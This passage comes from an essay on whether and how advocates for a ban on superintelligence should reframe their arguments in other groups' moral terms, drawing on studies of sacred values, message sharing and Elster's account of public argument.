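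Behaviour seemed to change too. People were less willing to donate to an environmental cause after reading a fictional report that many organisations had launched green campaigns for profit. Ruttan and Nordgren think such reports change people's idea of how others normally treat the value. Earlier research would have predicted that people would defend the value, but they found that its standing fell only when participants saw no clear threat to it. For example, a company that offered to sell off a nature reserve would cause outrage, but one that advertises its love of nature causes very little.

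The last study used a real scandal. In 2015 two senators, one of them John McCain, reported that the American military had been paying National Football League teams to put on patriotic displays. Ruttan and Nordgren asked people whether they had heard of this "paid patriotism" and whether teams should be free to drop the national anthem. Those who knew of the payments were less likely to say that teams should never drop it, however great the benefits. The difference remained after controlling for politics, education and military service. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because the researchers couldn't assign people to know about the scandal, and those who follow such stories may already have been more cynical.

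Unlike the equipment company, Dana doesn't profit from the commandment. In Ethical Systems' *The Psychological Cost of Companies Sounding Ethical for Money*, Ruttan says that if people saw intense commitment behind a company's stated values, "we might not see this effect". Her example is Patagonia, a clothing company that discourages customers from replacing their jackets and offers to repair the old ones. An advocate who had given up a well-paid job at an AI company would have made a similar sacrifice. AE Studio was more open to the charge of self-interest, since it does the kind of research it wanted lawmakers to fund.

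The studies don't cover an unselfish speaker who uses a value without holding it. The explanation about norms could also apply to her, since the congregation would see someone treating the commandment as useful. Being candid might make this worse, because a frank atheist shows the members that people who don't revere the commandment can use it, whereas a speaker who passes for a Baptist appears to revere it. Dana can avoid this conflict between being honest and preserving the value's standing by appealing to a value she holds or by letting a believer invoke the commandment.

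Ruttan's practical advice is more supportive of some kinds of reframing. In a blog post also called *Instrumental use erodes sacred values*, Ruttan (2021) urges charities to connect their causes to sacred values and to resist describing them in more instrumental terms, such as the economic case for protecting nature. Applied to AI, this favours telling conservatives that they should preserve what earlier generations built over telling them that safe systems will sell better. She finds the advice hard to follow herself. She tells her business students that social responsibility benefits companies, because she feels she has to make that case to have any legitimacy in a business school, but she adds, "I don't feel great about that."

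### Addressing a person as a type

A message designed for a type of person can be insulting even if the advocate admires the value it appeals to. Reinero and colleagues found that wrong guesses about people's values can backfire, but a correct guess can also insult them. A conservative who hears only about patriotism might reasonably suspect that the speaker thinks he couldn't follow an explanation of how engineers train AI systems.

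This objection is much stronger against appeals to values that surveys attribute to people than against appeals to values they have publicly adopted. Somebody who joins a Baptist church has declared that the Ten Commandments matter, so a visitor who brings up the first commandment is taking that person at their word. Joining the Republican Party involves no declaration about purity, so an advocate who appeals to purity because the audience votes Republican is relying on a statistic about other Republican voters.

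Even a value that people adopt publicly is only part of who they are. The Baptists are also parents, employees and citizens, and some may be engineers. Dana could make the stewardship argument in addition to the extinction argument, not in place of it. Then she isn't deciding for them which reasons they can handle, and those who find the religious argument weak have another to consider.

### Whether the advocate would listen in return

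Suppose the members discuss Dana's talk and decide that the commandment also warns against making an idol of survival. They conclude that Christians should trust God and leave the engineers alone. Their reasoning wouldn't persuade Dana. She wants them to follow the commandment when it supports her view, and would disregard it otherwise.

Some of this one-sidedness is harmless. In Billingham's example, Deborah rejects the authority of the Torah and will never give up pork because of it, but she still does Charles a kindness if she warns him that there is lard in the pastry. Deborah wants nothing from Charles, but Dana wants the congregation's help, so its members can ask what she is offering in return.

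One way to judge whether reframing is respectful is to reverse the roles. Suppose a Baptist minister addresses people who worry about AI because of the expected value of preventing extinction. He tells them that, by their own arithmetic, a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else, so they should come to church. Blaise Pascal made roughly this argument to sceptics in the seventeenth century, in gambling terms, although his own faith owed more to a religious experience. The minister's listeners probably wouldn't feel insulted. They would attack the arithmetic, and a few might start to distrust calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous rewards. They would have reason to complain if the minister left before they could answer, or kept using the argument elsewhere after they had shown him a mistake in it.

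By that standard, Dana has to listen to the Baptists' reply and stop using the argument if they show that it fails, but she doesn't have to be open to believing in God. She can also let their values affect what she asks for. If they think stewardship permits a machine that people can control, she could press her organisation to support lifting the ban once people can control the machine. The organisation would have to change its demand for everybody and say so publicly, or it would be promising different audiences different policies.

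The Future of Life Institute respected religious groups' values to some extent when it let them choose their own red lines for AI. However, a campaign that sends pastors finished sermon material asks them to approve a demand that others have already decided on.

### Support that rests on one reason

People who support a policy for one reason may stop supporting it when that reason no longer applies. Suppose an advocate persuades Luis, a long-haul truck driver, to support a prohibition on superintelligence because a machine that can do every job will take his. The advocate's own reason is the risk of extinction, which Luis has never thought much about and the advocate doesn't mention. The table shows how later events would affect each reason.

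| What happens next | Does Luis's reason still support the ban? | Does the danger of extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| The government guarantees his income for life | Only if he values the work as well as the pay | Yes |
| The law reserves truck driving for humans | No, if he cares only about his own job | Yes |
| Ordinary driverless trucks replace him first | No, because he has no job left to protect | Yes |
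| Trucking jobs last ten years longer than the advocate predicted | Less than before | Yes |
| Scientists show that a superintelligence can be controlled | Yes | Hardly |

The third row should worry advocates most. AI would probably take many jobs before anyone built a superintelligence, so Luis's reason could disappear just as the danger the advocate cares about grew. After losing his job, he might even want the most capable AI possible if he received a share of the profits. In the fourth row, Luis may also conclude that the people who warned him were wrong about AI in general, and dismiss what they say about extinction.

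Whether a second reason would help depends on how the two combine. Suppose, purely for illustration, that any given reason has a 30 per cent chance of lapsing within five years and that the chances are independent. With one reason, Luis has a 70 per cent chance of still supporting the ban. If he also fears extinction, and either reason would be enough alone, he leaves only if both lapse, so his chance of staying rises to 91 per cent (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). But if he dislikes government bans and needs both reasons to overcome that dislike, his chance of staying falls to 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7). The advocate should therefore want Luis to understand the danger of extinction well enough for it to persuade him on its own.

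A defender of convergence can say that a varied coalition is safer than a uniform one. A coalition that opposes superintelligence for one shared reason loses all its supporters if that reason fails, while a coalition of five equal groups with different reasons would lose only a fifth. This partly answers the critics who worry about trust, but only if the reasons are independent. They may not be, since the events in the first and third rows could happen to millions of workers in the same few years.

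Fragile support can also last long enough for a law to pass, and legislators seldom repeal a law as soon as some of its supporters lose interest. Moral arguments sometimes have the opposite drawback of leaving people less willing to compromise, as the hiring-algorithm experiments suggested.

Luis does nothing wrong if he leaves. He supported the ban to protect his work, and if it no longer does that, he has no reason of his own to keep supporting it. An advocate who respects his judgment has to accept this. The advocate can still tell him about the other reason, though ideally they would have done so much earlier. Hoping that he won't notice would mean using his support without caring what he thinks.

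### Who will pass the message on

Campaigns depend on supporters to repeat their messages, and some supporters object to reframed ones. In *Navigating ideological divides in digital spaces*, Gamez-Djokic, Mooijman and colleagues (2026) ran five online experiments with about 3,500 participants to test whether people would share messages for a cause they already supported when those messages used the other side's moral language.

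Two of the experiments, with 378 and 392 people, were about abortion. Participants read a message from a hypothetical local organisation that either supported or opposed abortion rights. One version used the language of care and fairness, describing autonomy, rights and harm to individuals. The other used binding language about the sanctity of the family, social order and spiritual purity. Liberals were significantly less willing to share the message supporting abortion rights when it used binding language. Conservatives were about equally willing to share either version of the message opposing abortion rights.

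The next two experiments found the same difference on immigration. One tested a message against separating migrant families on 1,468 people, and the other tested a message for stronger border control on 922. The researchers asked some participants about posting the message publicly, where thousands might see it, and others about endorsing it anonymously. There was some evidence that liberals were slightly more reluctant in public.

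In the last experiment, 389 people read about a company that was damaging the environment or dismissing allegations of sexual harassment, then rated whether sharing the message would spread liberal or conservative values. Liberals thought the binding version would spread conservative values, and those who thought so were less willing to share it. In *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* (Dolan, 2026), Gamez-Djokic says the researchers had expected reluctance on both sides. She also notes that most of the sharing was hypothetical and that some of the evidence for the explanation is only correlational. The online samples leaned slightly liberal, so very conservative people might respond differently.

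These results seem to conflict with those of Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, who found most liberals willing to use a conservative message. But that message was for a workshop of conservatives, where the choice of words has an obvious purpose. A social media post also reaches the sharer's friends, who may take the words as the sharer's own. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla also raise the possibility that people with strong moral convictions find it taboo to appeal to the other side's values at all, however well the appeal would work.

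A campaign against superintelligence would run into this problem if it warned about a plague on the body of mankind and relied on liberal volunteers to spread the warning. American liberals now worry more than conservatives do about AI ending humanity, so they are probably the larger pool of volunteers. The campaign could give them a message about care and ask conservatives to write and circulate their own. Or it could use care and fairness for everybody, since the conservatives in these experiments didn't mind sharing such messages. The experiments don't prove that care would persuade conservatives about AI, because the participants were sharing causes they already supported, but they do suggest that conservatives don't see care and fairness as somebody else's values.

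### What speaking in others' terms does to the speaker

The objections so far assume that borrowing a value leaves the advocate unchanged. The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster gave a reason to doubt this. *The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) compares three views of politics. On one, people have fixed private interests, vote in secret and get the best available compromise. The other two treat politics as a public activity, and on one of them, arguing in public may change what people want.

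In Elster's explanation, a speaker in a public debate can't just say that a policy would be good for him, so he has to claim that it serves everybody. If he keeps saying this, he may eventually care about everybody, even if he was pretending at first. Elster compared this to Pascal's advice that sceptics go through the motions of religion until they believe. He doubted how reliably public debate improves people, but he later wrote of the civilising force of hypocrisy.

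Pretending also restricts what a speaker can do next. *Strategic Uses of Argument* (Elster, 1995) observes that negotiators often try to present their threats as warnings. A warning has to be believable as a prediction, so they must give up any threat that wouldn't pass for a warning. Dana faces similar limits if she argues from the first commandment. She has to study it, and she can't ask the congregation for anything it plainly doesn't support. Once she has told them that nobody should revere a machine, she will look like an opportunist if she says nothing about colleagues who talk of superintelligence as a saviour.

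Elster's speaker addresses everyone at once, so anyone can hold him to what he says. An advocate who talks about marriage to one audience and inequality to another faces little of this pressure, because nobody has heard both talks. A chatbot that privately tailors its argument to each voter faces almost none. A campaign could restore some of the pressure by publishing every version of its message on one page, so that each audience could read what the others are told.

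The habit might also change Dana's own views in ways she never intended. If she spends years telling churches that a mind above our own is forbidden, she may come to believe it, and oppose even the controllable superintelligence that she once hoped would cure diseases. The Baptists could then no longer complain that she was only using their values, though her old colleagues might think she had adopted those values because she had argued from them for so long.
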